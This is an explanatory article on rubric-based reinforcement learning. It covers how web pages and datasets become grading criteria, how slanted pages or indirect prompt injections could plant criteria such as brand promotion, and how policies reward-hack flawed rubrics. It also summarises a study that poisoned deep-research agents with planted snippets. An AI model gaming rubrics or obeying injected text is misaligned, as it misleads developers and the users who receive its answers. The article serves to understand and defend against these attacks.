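# Manipulated grading text in AI training data: how it could steer rewards, and how to screen for it

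## How written criteria become a training reward

Grading text is any text that states how to judge an answer or records a judgement of one, such as a marking scheme, a model answer, a score, or a vote between two replies. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT, use it late in training. By then a model can continue almost any piece of writing, and developers use grading text to make some continuations more likely than others. Part of that text now comes from web pages, research papers and public datasets, so people outside the developing company can write or change it. Doing so to alter what a model learns is a form of data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data.

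How much manipulated grading text can affect a model depends on how training turns written criteria into changes to the model. Most of that process is simple arithmetic.

### One round of training

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, receives a score for each, and is adjusted to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The model being trained is called the policy, and the score is called the reward. A common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) for a mathematics model.

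In each round, the policy answers a question several times, and the answers differ because it picks its words partly at random. Each answer gets a score. The algorithm compares each score with the group's average, then adjusts the policy's internal parameters so that answers above the average become more likely and answers below it less likely. A cap on the size of each step and a penalty for moving far from a reference copy of the model keep the changes gradual. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on the company's reasoning model, used 16.

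In this basic loop, the criteria affect the policy only through numerical rewards and never appear in its input. Anyone who changes the criteria can therefore change the policy without adding any text to its input.

### Four kinds of text behind the score

Pairwise preferences are the form with the least writing. A person or a model compares two answers to the same question and marks one as better, without stating why. Developers usually collect many of these votes and use them to train a reward model, a separate model that outputs a reward for any new answer.

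A reference answer is a solution already accepted as correct. When one is available, the reward can be simple. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a set-up in which an answer earns 1 if it is equivalent to the reference and 0 if it is not. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it suits mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer.

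A rubric is a list of written criteria, usually weighted, that a language model acting as a judge uses to score an answer. Most rubrics in current training work are written for a single question.

General principles, such as "be honest" or "avoid harm", apply to every question. A set of them is often called a constitution, after Constitutional AI, a 2022 method that used written principles to guide a model's feedback on answers. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) treats a constitution and a rubric as the same object at two levels of detail, with the constitution setting out what matters before the question is known and the rubric spelling out what that means for the question at hand. Changing a line in a constitution can affect every question in training, while changing a line in a question's own rubric can affect only that question.

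Real training runs mix these forms. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that has since been extended, the last training phase of DeepSeek-R1 combined rule-based checks for reasoning with preference-based rewards for helpfulness and safety. A training method can also turn one form into another. In *MatrixReward* (2026), one model reads a question from a public dataset and the four answers stored with it, then writes three to five weighted criteria. A second model uses those criteria to judge eight new answers from the policy. A flaw in a stored answer could therefore become a criterion and affect the reward, even if no trace of the answer itself remains.

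### Scoring an answer against a rubric

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, a system for long research questions, give the rubric score in this form:

$$S(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\mathrm{JUDGE}(r_k,y)}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

Here x is the question and y the answer. The rubric for x has K criteria; r_k is the text of criterion k and w_k is its weight, which is negative when the criterion describes a fault. JUDGE(r_k, y) is the judge's verdict on that criterion, which is 0 for unmet, 0.5 for partly met, and 1 for met. The denominator sums only the positive weights, so an answer that meets every positive criterion and has none of the listed faults scores 1, while an answer that has listed faults and meets few positive criteria can score below 0.

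In this example, the policy writes four answers to the question "How do I keep a bunch of cut basil fresh for a week?", and a judge grades them against an invented rubric with four criteria. The judge reads the question, one answer and one criterion, returns a verdict, and moves on to the next criterion. Answer A states that cold is bad for basil but doesn't explain what cold does to the leaves, so it earns half credit on the third criterion.

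| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the reader to stand the stems in water | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Advises against the refrigerator | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Explains that cold blackens the leaves | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recommends sealing wet leaves in a bag | −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Score** | | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| **Advantage** | | 1.12 | 0.12 | 0.37 | −1.61 |

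For answer A the sum is 5 + 3 + 1 = 9, divided by the positive weights, 10. The last row is what GRPO uses for the update. It is the group-relative advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{S_i-\mathrm{mean}(S_1,\dots,S_G)}{\mathrm{std}(S_1,\dots,S_G)}$$

S_i is the score of answer i, G is the number of answers in the group, and std is the standard deviation of their scores, which measures how widely they spread. The four scores above have a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of about 0.40. Answer B is mediocre but still scores slightly above the mean, because D's low score brings the mean down. In the simplest version of GRPO, every token (a word or piece of a word) receives the answer's whole advantage, regardless of which sentence earned the credit.

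A criterion, altered or not, has no effect if every answer in a group gets the same verdict on it, because it adds the same amount to each score and the subtraction in the formula removes that amount. Shao and colleagues therefore discard such criteria during training and keep the ones that spread the answers furthest apart. The choice of denominator also cancels as long as the rubric score is the whole reward, since every answer to a question shares the same denominator.

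Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify small differences in score. If four answers score 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.55, the last has an advantage of about 1.73, the same as if the scores were 0, 0, 0 and 1. A criterion of small weight can therefore decide the direction of an update when the answers tie on everything else. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator, as *OR Else* (2026) explains, but it is meant to prevent division by zero and has little effect on a spread of this size. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) discusses a proposal to drop the standard deviation. Doing so weakens the signal from hard questions on which only a few answers succeed.

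### What the judge contributes

Judges differ in how finely they grade. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) has its judge give each criterion a whole number from 0 to 4 and divides by 4, while *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) asks for yes, part or no. In some set-ups, the judge reads the whole rubric, with labels such as "Essential" or "Optional" instead of numerical weights, and returns one overall rating rather than scores to be summed. Nobody can recompute the weighting in these set-ups because it happens inside the judge.

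The same rubric can also reward different things under different judges, so screening the rubric's text is not enough to ensure a sound reward. *QUBRIC* (2026) changed the judge while keeping the questions, rubrics and training settings fixed. A judge from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet family rewarded longer responses, and more of the trained policy's outputs then reached the maximum length.

### Why rubrics spread from 2025

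Many tasks have no verifiable reward. No program can check, for example, whether a reply to a worried patient is accurate, complete and suitably cautious, and correct replies may have hardly a sentence in common. The older solution was a reward model trained on preferences. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (July 2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues object that such models learn to respond to length, formatting and the habits of the people who voted, and that they need large numbers of comparisons. Written criteria had already been used to evaluate models and guide safety training. The paper used a separate rubric for each question directly as the reward in reinforcement learning.

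Gunjal and colleagues built two sets of about 20,000 questions each, one in medicine and one in science. OpenAI models wrote the rubrics from the reference answers in existing datasets, with an average of about 7.5 criteria per question. The model being trained, a small open model called Qwen2.5-7B, gave 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini judged them. Their best variant, which used a single overall rating, beat training on a 1-to-10 rating without a rubric by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the gain was 7%.

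GPT-4o-mini was the judge during training and also graded the HealthBench answers in that comparison, so part of the larger gain may reflect the policy having learned what that judge scores highly. The multiple-choice gain, which does not depend on a judge's scoring habits, is considerably smaller.

A further experiment in the same paper says more about where the quality of a rubric comes from. All the policies in it trained on HealthBench questions and then faced 1,000 others:

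| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Plain rating by the judge | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The model-written rubrics matched the human rubrics when the model was given a reference answer, but did only about as well as a simple comparison with the reference when it wasn't. The source material that the rubric writer reads therefore makes a difference of several points, so it is worth supplying, and its origin matters.

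Cost also led developers to automate rubric writing. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) report in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* that 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria. Few developers can repeat that for every subject, so they use a rubric writer, a language model that produces rubrics at scale from questions and often from source documents. In some systems, including *DR Tulu*, those documents come from a web search.

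### Error, manipulation and reward hacking

A bad reward can have quite different origins, and discussions of rubrics often run them together.

A criterion can be poor because of an honest mistake. The science set from Gunjal and colleagues includes a question about whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, and how "immulcifiers" could affect solubility. The word looks like a garbled "emulsifiers". The rubric writer carried it over into a criterion, worth 4 of the 24 positive points, for explaining how immulcifiers could modify solubility. An answer can earn those points by treating immulcifiers as a real substance, and may lose them by questioning the word.

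Such errors are common enough to matter. Chen and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 55.6% without a rubric to 42.9% with naively generated ones. In *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), a stress test of automatically generated rubrics, an answer that broke the task's rules outscored an honest one in 8% to 26% of cases, depending on the rubric writer. The measured rate also depends on how experimenters verify a violation. On a fixed set of attacks and judge scores, changing the verification method moved the rate between 33.3% and 75.6%.

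A planted criterion is a rubric item that exists because someone who wanted a particular outcome shaped a source page to produce it. It may be clear, plausible and easy to apply, and the judge may apply it correctly. Suppose the basil rubric gains a fifth line, "recommends a particular brand of herb jar", with a weight of 4, and only answer B names the jar. The positive weights now add up to 14. Although neither answer has changed, B's score rises to 9/14, level with A's. B's advantage rises from 0.12 to 0.78, while A's falls from 1.12 to 0.78.

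Reward hacking occurs when the policy raises its reward without doing the task better. Shan and Shao describe it as overfitting to a brittle rubric. The policy doesn't need to plan this. Some answers happen to exploit a flaw in the grading, score higher than others in their group, and become more likely in the next round. The flaw may be an accidental error or a planted line in the rubric. The judge may also misapply a sound criterion. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists cases in which a judge gave full credit for a requirement that the answer had only partly met.

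The herb jar example shows how manipulation can lead to reward hacking. The seller plants the line, and over successive rounds the policy learns to mention the jar. Once every answer in a group mentions it, the line no longer affects the advantage, but the policy keeps mentioning the jar. If a careless rubric writer had taken the same line from an honest shopping guide, the scores, advantages and resulting behavior would have been identical. To tell the two cases apart, a developer needs to know where the line came from.

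## How text from the open web reaches the reward

Some training pipelines run a web search when they build or update a rubric, so a page published the day before can affect it. Others start from a stored collection of documents, so later changes to the original pages have no effect. In both designs, a language model usually reads the source and rewrites parts of it as criteria. The pipelines differ in who can write the source, how late a change to it can still affect the rubric, and what the developers check before training.

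### Live search in DR Tulu

DR Tulu is an 8-billion-parameter model that searches for sources and writes long answers with citations. Shao and colleagues trained it with reinforcement learning on about 9,000 questions. About 5,000 came from Search Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots that search the web, and from OpenScholar, a project on answering scientific questions. The other 4,000 came from the sets that Gunjal and colleagues had built, and started with the rubrics already attached to them.

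For the first 5,000 questions, rubric writing begins before training. A program sends each question to a web search service, joins the retrieved documents to the question, and gives the combined text to GPT-4.1, which writes a set of criteria. In the published algorithm, the search results go straight to the rubric writer. Shao and colleagues call these criteria persistent because they stay in the question's rubric until training ends.

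GPT-4.1 adds more criteria to the rubric during training. The policy answers each question several times and runs its own searches for each answer. It can request snippets from Google, the text of a web page, or paragraphs from scientific papers, and a small extra reward encourages it to search up to three times. GPT-4.1 then receives the question, the existing criteria, and all the answers with their search results, and writes up to five new criteria. Positive criteria reward strengths or relevant new information the rubric does not yet cover, while negative ones penalise faults, such as copying retrieved text word for word to improve the citation score.

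GPT-4.1 is instructed to produce criteria that separate the answers it has been given. Suppose only one answer to the basil question draws on a certain gardening page, and it repeats a tip from that page. Because the tip sets this answer apart, it is a natural candidate for a new criterion. If GPT-4.1 adopts it, the judge will score every answer to the question on a tip found in a single search.

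Criteria would pile up over a long run, so a rule prunes the ones written during training. After each round of answers, a program calculates the standard deviation of the answers' scores on each criterion. It removes every criterion on which all the answers scored the same, ranks the rest from the widest spread to the narrowest, and keeps a fixed number from the top. In this invented example there is room for two:

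| Criterion written during training | Verdicts on four answers | Standard deviation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises against washing the leaves first | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | Kept |
| Gives a room temperature | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.43 | Kept |
| Explains how to trim the stems | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.22 | Dropped |
| Mentions basil by name | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | Dropped |

This ranking does not depend on whether a criterion is true or which page it came from. When every verdict is 0 or 1, the spread is greatest if half the answers meet the criterion. An arbitrary criterion that half the answers happen to meet therefore ranks above an essential one that nearly all of them meet. A new criterion also counts towards one update before the rule can remove it. Persistent criteria are never pruned, so one that every answer meets stays in the rubric and counts again as soon as the answers differ on it.

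Shao and colleagues checked whether the criteria were true, but to analyse the method, not to filter the rubrics. They used an OpenAI model with web search to separate criteria that state a specific fact from those that only name a topic to cover, and then to check the facts.

| How GPT-4.1 wrote the criteria | Share that state a fact | Factuality score, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Without search | 22% | 0.94 |
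| From the initial web search | 56% | 0.97 |
| During training, from answers and their search results | 52% | 1.00 |

Search changed accuracy only a little because accuracy was already high, but it more than doubled the share of criteria specific enough to be false. The factuality score can overstate accuracy, because claims that the checking model could neither confirm nor refute did not lower it.

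### Rubrics mined from popular pages

*QuRL* (Wei, Zong and colleagues, 2026) also takes criteria from the web, mining a rubric for each open-ended question and using it as the reward. The paper reports a 17-point gain on its evaluation benchmark.

An unofficial summary on the website Paper Notes describes how *QuRL* turns web pages into grading rubrics. A program searches the web with keywords from the question and ranks the pages it finds by click-through rate, the share of people who open a link after seeing it. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, condenses each page to the arguments, background and examples relevant to the question. A language model then uses the condensed pages to write several candidate rubrics covering content and style. A filter discards rubrics that give different answers similar scores and merges criteria that recur across the candidates.

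All of this happens before training starts, so a page can affect the reward only if it is online and popular at the time of the search. According to the summary, the process produced 800 questions with rubrics for training and another 400 for testing, and people verified the test set. The summary mentions no human check of the training set, whose rubrics determined the reward.

Click-through rate is weak evidence that a page is accurate, though the argument for using it is that widely read pages tend to be better. People click before reading the page, so the rate depends heavily on its title and its position in the results. The summary describes a correlation of 0.209 as surpassing one of 0.210, so its other figures may also contain errors.

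### Rubrics from stored documents

A model can learn to search the web without live web pages shaping its rubrics. *DEEPRUBRIC* draws its source material from local copies of Wikipedia and OpenScholar's collection of papers. DeepSeek-V3.2 splits a topic into narrower and narrower questions and retrieves documents for each. It then uses the questions and documents to write one training question together with its criteria, and links each factual criterion to the documents that support it. GPT-5.1 checks the evidence, the match between question and rubric, and any overlap between criteria, then keeps, revises or drops each pair. This process produced 9,064 training examples from about 10,000 candidates.

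The policy searched only these local copies during training. With live search tools at test time, it matched or beat DR Tulu. Its reinforcement learning took about 750 GPU-hours, while Shao and colleagues used 27,000 for their final run. The two projects also used different questions, judges and checks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a fixed collection. The result does show that a research model can match DR Tulu without rubrics built from live pages.

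Later edits to a web page don't affect a stored copy, but the copy keeps whatever was on the page when it was made. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, for example, and an error present at that time stays in the copy after editors have fixed the original.

*Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026) uses a collection that is harder for outsiders to add documents to. It holds roughly 100,000 documents from the Office of Scientific and Technical Information, which gathers research funded by the US Department of Energy. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, first describes each document's type, main contribution and central concepts. It then writes questions, each with a supporting passage and a rubric of five to ten weighted criteria. A final step adds expected terms and hints on how to verify each criterion.

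The judge, the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, receives the supporting passage along with the rubric, so source text reaches the reward both as criteria and in its original wording, at up to 50,000 characters. DR Tulu's judge receives only the question, the answer and one criterion at a time, so source text reaches it only through what GPT-4.1 wrote or the policy repeated.

Bhattarai and colleagues check the structure of each example and discard it if the question is empty, a field is missing, a weight is negative, or the rubric has too few criteria or too little total weight. These checks don't detect a false criterion with a valid weight.

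Training raised the policy's score on unseen rubrics from 26.1% to 71.7%. The judge used in training also gave these scores, and Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured how well it agrees with people. On GPQA-Diamond, which is scored without a judge, accuracy rose from 24.2% to 32.3%. The starting accuracy is about what guessing among four options would give, so part of the gain may come from the model handling the test's format better. These results come from a single training run.

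Research papers are another common source. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) train a model to write better research plans. For each paper, Meta's Llama-4-Maverick picks out up to three insights and turns each into a research goal, a list of 15 criteria and a reference solution. Anthropic's Claude-4-Sonnet cuts each list to ten criteria and selects the best resulting example from each paper. A copy of the plan-writing model, frozen before training, then judges the plans. It counts a criterion as met only if the relevant part of the plan also satisfies seven general guidelines, such as giving enough detail and having no overlooked flaws.

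The machine learning set contains 6,872 training goals from papers accepted by two major conferences. A second set contains 6,573 goals from arXiv, where researchers post papers without peer review, and a third set comes from open-access medical papers.

Goel and colleagues also ran the most direct human check of rubric quality in any of these pipelines. Twenty-five machine learning experts examined 100 goals, with three experts per goal, and rated 84% of the criteria as necessary for a good plan. The goals came from a test set built on about the top 2% of conference papers, so the figure is a better guide to rubrics from highly rated machine learning papers than to rubrics from unreviewed preprints. Rubric quality may differ between the two, since the model trained on medical papers did better on the arXiv test than the model trained on arXiv papers. Goel and colleagues speculate that the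 lack of peer review may explain this result.

The selection step made little difference to training. A smaller policy satisfied 29.7% of criteria with the step and 28.8% without it, each with a margin of error of 0.9 points.

Documents can also shape the tests that developers use to compare finished models. A language model wrote the rubrics in *ResearchQA* (2025) partly from survey articles, which are the source of about 61% of the final criteria. Some of these criteria check whether an answer cites a particular article. Both DR Tulu and *DEEPRUBRIC* report scores on this benchmark, so the choice of surveys can influence which training method appears to work better.

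### Training tasks from pretraining text

Pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns to continue text, uses enormous collections of web pages. In *ARES*, Li, Bao and colleagues (2026) reuse such collections to build reinforcement learning tasks. They sampled about 100 million tokens from DCLM, FineWeb-Edu and FinePDFs, three public datasets whose text comes from Common Crawl, an archive of the open web. The collection is fixed, but its text can come from anyone whose page or PDF the crawler saved.

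Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview filters out poor documents. Claude-Sonnet-4.5 assigns each remaining document a subject and up to three kinds of reader, such as a medical professional, a student or a family caregiver. Gemini then writes a question for such a reader, a reference answer and a weighted rubric, all in one pass. Claude checks that the question makes sense without the document, that its wording doesn't reveal the answer, and that the reference answer is faithful to the document. It also checks that the rubric's criteria are well formed, cover the main requirements and have sensible weights. After these checks and the removal of duplicates, 71.6% of the material remained, which came to 101,847 questions with about 1.1 million criteria. Roughly a quarter of the criteria penalise faults.

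The faithfulness test compares the answer with the document, so it would pass an accurate summary of a false claim. Li and colleagues warn that the rubrics may carry over biases from the source documents.

Webscale-RL, a 2026 pipeline by Cen and colleagues, also turns pretraining documents into training tasks. Discussions of rubrics sometimes group it with *ARES*, but Li and colleagues describe it as extracting questions with short answers and using verifiable rewards, with no rubric or weights. A document can therefore affect which answer counts as correct, but it can't add requirements for style, emphasis or what else the answer should mention.

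### Votes as preference data

Online communities produce grading text without writing any criteria. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset contains about 385,000 comparisons between Reddit comments in 18 subject areas, from cooking to legal advice. Each example has a post with a question and two replies. If the later reply has the higher score, the dataset marks it as preferred. An earlier reply has longer to collect votes, so a later one that overtakes it probably appealed more to readers.

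Reddit users write the comments and cast the votes, and anyone can open an account. A simple rule converts the scores into preferences without a language model, and minimum scores exclude posts and comments that attracted little attention. Voters may have rewarded accuracy, humour or agreement with their own opinion, and a reward model trained on these preferences may learn any of the three. A reviewer can read the criterion in a written rubric and object to it, but the votes come with no stated criterion.

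### The pipelines compared

| Pipeline | Who can write the source | When the text is fetched | What transforms it | Checks that the developers report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues, persistent criteria | Anyone whose page the search returns | Once, before training | GPT-4.1 | Later analysis of factuality |
| Shao and colleagues, later criteria | Anyone whose page or paper the policy finds | Throughout training | The policy, then GPT-4.1 | Pruning by spread of scores; later analysis of factuality |
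| Wei and colleagues | Anyone whose page attracts clicks | Once, before training | Qwen2.5-7B, then a rubric writer | Click-through ranking; filter for spread and repeatability |
| *DEEPRUBRIC* | Wikipedia editors and authors of papers, up to the copying date | Stored copy | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.1 checks evidence, scope and overlap |
| Bhattarai and colleagues | Authors of US government-funded research | Stored collection | GPT-OSS-120B | Structure only |
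| Goel and colleagues | Authors of conference papers, medical papers and preprints | Stored collection | Llama-4-Maverick | Claude-4-Sonnet selects; experts rate a sample |
| Li and colleagues | Anyone whose page or PDF is in the web archive | Stored collection | Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | Claude-Sonnet-4.5 checks question, answer and rubric |
| Webscale-RL | Anyone whose text is in the pretraining data | Stored collection | A language model, into short answers | Only answers that a program can match |
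| Stanford Human Preferences | Reddit users | Stored collection | A rule based on scores and timing | Minimum scores |

The entries for Wei and colleagues rely on the unofficial summary for everything except the use of online sources.

The timing column matters most to someone who wants to change a reward on purpose. For DR Tulu's persistent criteria, a page has to be in the search results when the rubric writer runs. For the later criteria, it can appear at any point in the run, provided the policy's searches find it. For a stored collection, the author has to change the page before it is copied, and may not know whether a developer will ever use the collection.

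Stored collections also make the process repeatable. A developer can run a new rubric writer on the same documents and see which criteria change. Bhattarai and colleagues store each example with a hash (a short code calculated from the contents of the source document), which can be used to find the document behind a suspicious criterion. Live search results may differ the next day, so a developer who wants to retrace a criterion has to save the pages when the search is run.

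### How much the source text adds

Outside text makes rubrics more specific, but its measured benefit to the trained model varies widely. Shao and colleagues compared three kinds of fixed rubric over 500 training steps, starting from a model that averaged 54.7 on four benchmarks. The average rose to 54.8 with one general rubric for all questions, 55.6 with rubrics that a model wrote for each question without search, and 56.7 with rubrics from web search. They describe the search-based rubrics as consistently better, although the rubrics written without search led to a slightly higher score on a test about scientific literature (83.2 against 82.8). In a longer run, adding new criteria during training brought a further gain of up to 2 points.

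According to the Paper Notes summary, web material made a much larger difference in *QuRL* than in DR Tulu. The trained model averaged 59.3 when the rubric writer had web material and 48.9 when it had only the question. *QuRL* used an older model that scored only 28.3 before training, so it had much more room to improve than DR Tulu did.

The comparison in *ARES* is less favourable to rubrics drawn from documents. Li and colleagues trained the same model on the same questions with four kinds of reward:

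| Reward | HealthBench | IFEval | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's overall rating, no rubric | 44.43 | 34.20 | 49.53 |
| One general rubric for every question | 45.97 | 45.66 | 51.79 |
| Similarity to the reference answer | 50.13 | 10.54 | 46.25 |
| Rubric written for each question | 41.45 | 54.88 | 52.69 |

The rubrics written for each question had the best average but the worst result on HealthBench, the clinical benchmark. Their lead over the general rubric comes from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about things like length and format. On the other six tests, the two did about equally well, with the general rubric averaging 52.81 and the question-specific rubrics 52.32. The general rubric is a short list of criteria such as accuracy, completeness and clarity, which nobody can change by editing a web page.

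These experiments give developers a stronger reason to use source text for research questions, where a judge needs facts it may not know, than for general training. Even for research questions, the gain in DR Tulu was about one point over rubrics a model wrote from memory.

### What companies have disclosed

Academic groups produced most of these pipelines, but several use commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to write or check the rubrics. This shows what the models can do when outside researchers use them, and is not evidence that the three companies train their own products on rubrics from web pages.

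Goel and colleagues did their work at Meta and released the dataset for anyone to use. In *From Preferences to Principles*, Saini, Kumar and colleagues at Apple generated a rubric for each question from retrieved evidence. Their method improved on the starting model by 6.5%, averaged over three aspects of answer quality, and they credit the retrieved evidence with better factual support. They present this as a research result and do not link it to a particular Apple product.

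The closest link to a working product is Yuanbao, the AI assistant of the Chinese company Tencent. *From Relevance to Utility* (2026) describes a reward model for Yuanbao's search function that uses rubrics to judge sets of search results. On 2,000 pairs of result sets, the reward model agreed with human reviewers 79.3% of the time with a rubric and 68.7% without one. Rubrics from several language models did slightly better than rubrics from a single one. Removing the criteria for faults reduced agreement the most, to 72.8%, while giving all criteria equal weight reduced it by only 0.3 points. These figures support the use of rubrics in a commercial product, but they don't show whether web text was used to write the rubrics.

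Web text can also enter commercial training through published datasets. Shao and colleagues released DR Tulu's training data, and Goel and colleagues released theirs, so a company can train on either without running its own searches. DR Tulu's data already includes reused material, since 4,000 of its questions came with rubrics from an earlier project. A developer who downloads such a dataset gets the finished criteria and has to trace them through the earlier project to learn which pages or answers they came from.

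## False claims and hidden instructions in source pages

Someone can change a rubric by changing a web page in two ways. They can slant the page's content, so that a model writing the rubric produces a bad criterion even when it works as intended. They can also add an indirect prompt injection, which is text in a document that a model treats as an instruction even though its user never gave it. A model can resist one of these attacks and still be vulnerable to the other, because the first depends on the model accepting the content as true and the second on it following the instruction.

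### Slanted content

Suppose a rubric writer searches the web for "Which water filter should I buy for a house with old lead pipes?" One result contains the false claim that boiling water removes lead. If the rubric writer accepts it, "tells the reader to boil the water" can become a required point. The judge then checks whether an answer contains that advice without checking whether the advice is right, so an answer that correctly warns against relying on boiling loses the points.

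A page can also promote a brand, and the rubric writer may then add the criterion "recommends brand X". A page can also present one side's position as the accepted standard. For example, an industry group that opposes paying for new pipes could describe household filters as the responsible solution, and answers that suggest replacing the pipes might then score lower under the resulting rubric.

Leaving something out can mislead a rubric writer just as well as a false claim can. A company that sells water filters has little reason to tell readers to test their water before buying, because the test may show that they don't need a filter. If the rubric writer relies on the company's page, the rubric may not mention testing, and a reviewer who reads the criteria one by one will find nothing to object to.

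The rubric writer has some protection because it can compare pages and draw on what it learned in pretraining. This protection is weakest where search is most useful, because a model that doesn't already know the facts is less able to spot a false claim.

Methods that harden rubrics against bad answers don't solve this problem. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a loop in which a model writes answers that satisfy the current rubric but do the task badly, and then repairs the rubric so that those answers score lower. This can expose a missing criterion, such as the water test. But a good answer that also recommends brand X satisfies the rubric and does the task well, so it doesn't trigger a repair that would remove the planted criterion.

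### What a planted criterion does to the reward

Suppose the policy writes four answers to the filter question. The rubric has three legitimate criteria and one planted criterion, all weighted equally. Answers B and D leave out the advice to test the water.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests a filter certified for lead | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Explains when to change the cartridge | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
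| Advises testing the water first | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recommends brand X (planted) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Score without the planted criterion** | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| **Advantage without it** | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| **Score with the planted criterion** | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Advantage with it** | 0 | 0 | +1.41 | −1.41 |

With the planted criterion, the mean score is 0.75 and the population standard deviation is about 0.177, which gives the advantages in the last row.

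Under the honest rubric, one of the two answers that recommend brand X has an advantage of +1 and the other −1, so they average 0. Under the altered rubric, answers that recommend the brand average +0.71 and those that don't average −0.71. Answers with and without the advice to test the water also average +0.71 and −0.71, compared with +1 and −1 under the honest rubric. The update therefore pushes the policy towards brand X as hard as it pushes towards advising a water test, the only honest criterion on which the answers differ. Answer A gets no reinforcement even though it meets every honest criterion, and B is no longer penalized for leaving out the test.

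Suppose the slanted page has also kept the advice about testing out of the rubric. With only the two remaining honest criteria, all four answers would tie and the policy would learn nothing from the question. With the planted criterion added, the scores become 0.67, 1, 1 and 0.67, with advantages of −1, +1, +1 and −1, so the update depends only on the brand. The update makes answers like A less likely, even though A is as helpful as C, and makes answers like B more likely.

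At the start of training, the planted criterion can have an effect only if at least one answer happens to name the brand. If each answer does so with probability p, the chance of this in a group of G answers is

$$1-(1-p)^G$$

For p = 1%, this is about 15% in a group of 16 and 47% in a group of 64. For a newly invented brand, p would be close to zero, and the planted criterion would have almost no effect. But a policy that searches the web during training, as DR Tulu's does, can find the brand on the same page the criterion came from.

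It is harder to predict how the policy will answer other questions. It could learn to name brand X whenever someone asks about filters, or it could learn to end answers on many topics with a product recommendation. The advantages aren't enough to predict this, because each update changes parameters that the model uses for every question.

### Instructions addressed to a model

A language model receives its developer's instructions and any retrieved web text as one stream of words. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) explain in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* that many applications have no reliable way to separate the two. An attacker could use injected text to ask a rubric writer to add a criterion or leave out the criteria for faults, or to ask a judge to award full marks.

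The pipeline determines which of these models an injection can reach. DR Tulu passes source text directly to its rubric writer but not to its judge, while Bhattarai and colleagues' pipeline passes it to both. The policy can also pass on an injection by copying text from a page into its answer. Research on judges already covers instructions inside answers. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies, including one of an attack that makes a judge choose the response the attacker wants.

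If a rubric writer obeys an injected instruction, the resulting criterion may look like any other, and the instruction itself may not appear in the rubric. A developer therefore has to check the source text to find it. Injection detectors scan that text for commands, but a page that merely praises brand X doesn't contain any.

### Planted text in research reports

The closest measurements of slanted content come from tests of deep-research agents, which search the web several times and write a report with citations. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, Cornell Tech, 2026) tested how easily someone could get a product or business into these reports by adding a short comment to a page that anyone can edit, such as a Reddit thread.

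Zhang and colleagues ran 176 questions through three open-source agents that used GPT-4o-mini. The questions fell into 11 groups, on topics such as antivirus software, restaurants and cancelling a subscription. For each agent and topic, the researchers chose one editable page that the agent's searches often returned. Whenever that page came up, a program added about 13 words promoting a fictional product or business to the search engine's snippet, which normally had about 25 words. The program changed the snippets only within the test, and the researchers posted nothing on the real web.

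| Agent | Search returned the altered snippet | Report named the fictional entity, when the snippet came up | Report named it, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

According to the paper's abstract, 38–51% of generated reports cite the planted content. In the detailed results, that range is the share of reports that name the entity, counting only runs where the search returned the altered snippet. Over all runs, the share is 22–37%, which is still high for one sentence on one page.

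The agents differ mainly in what they do with search results. Co-STORM adds every snippet to its notes, while OmniThink keeps only the passages closest in meaning to the section it is writing. DR Tulu handles search results more like Co-STORM when it writes its initial rubrics, but its rubric writer is a different model with a different task, so the percentages don't apply to it.

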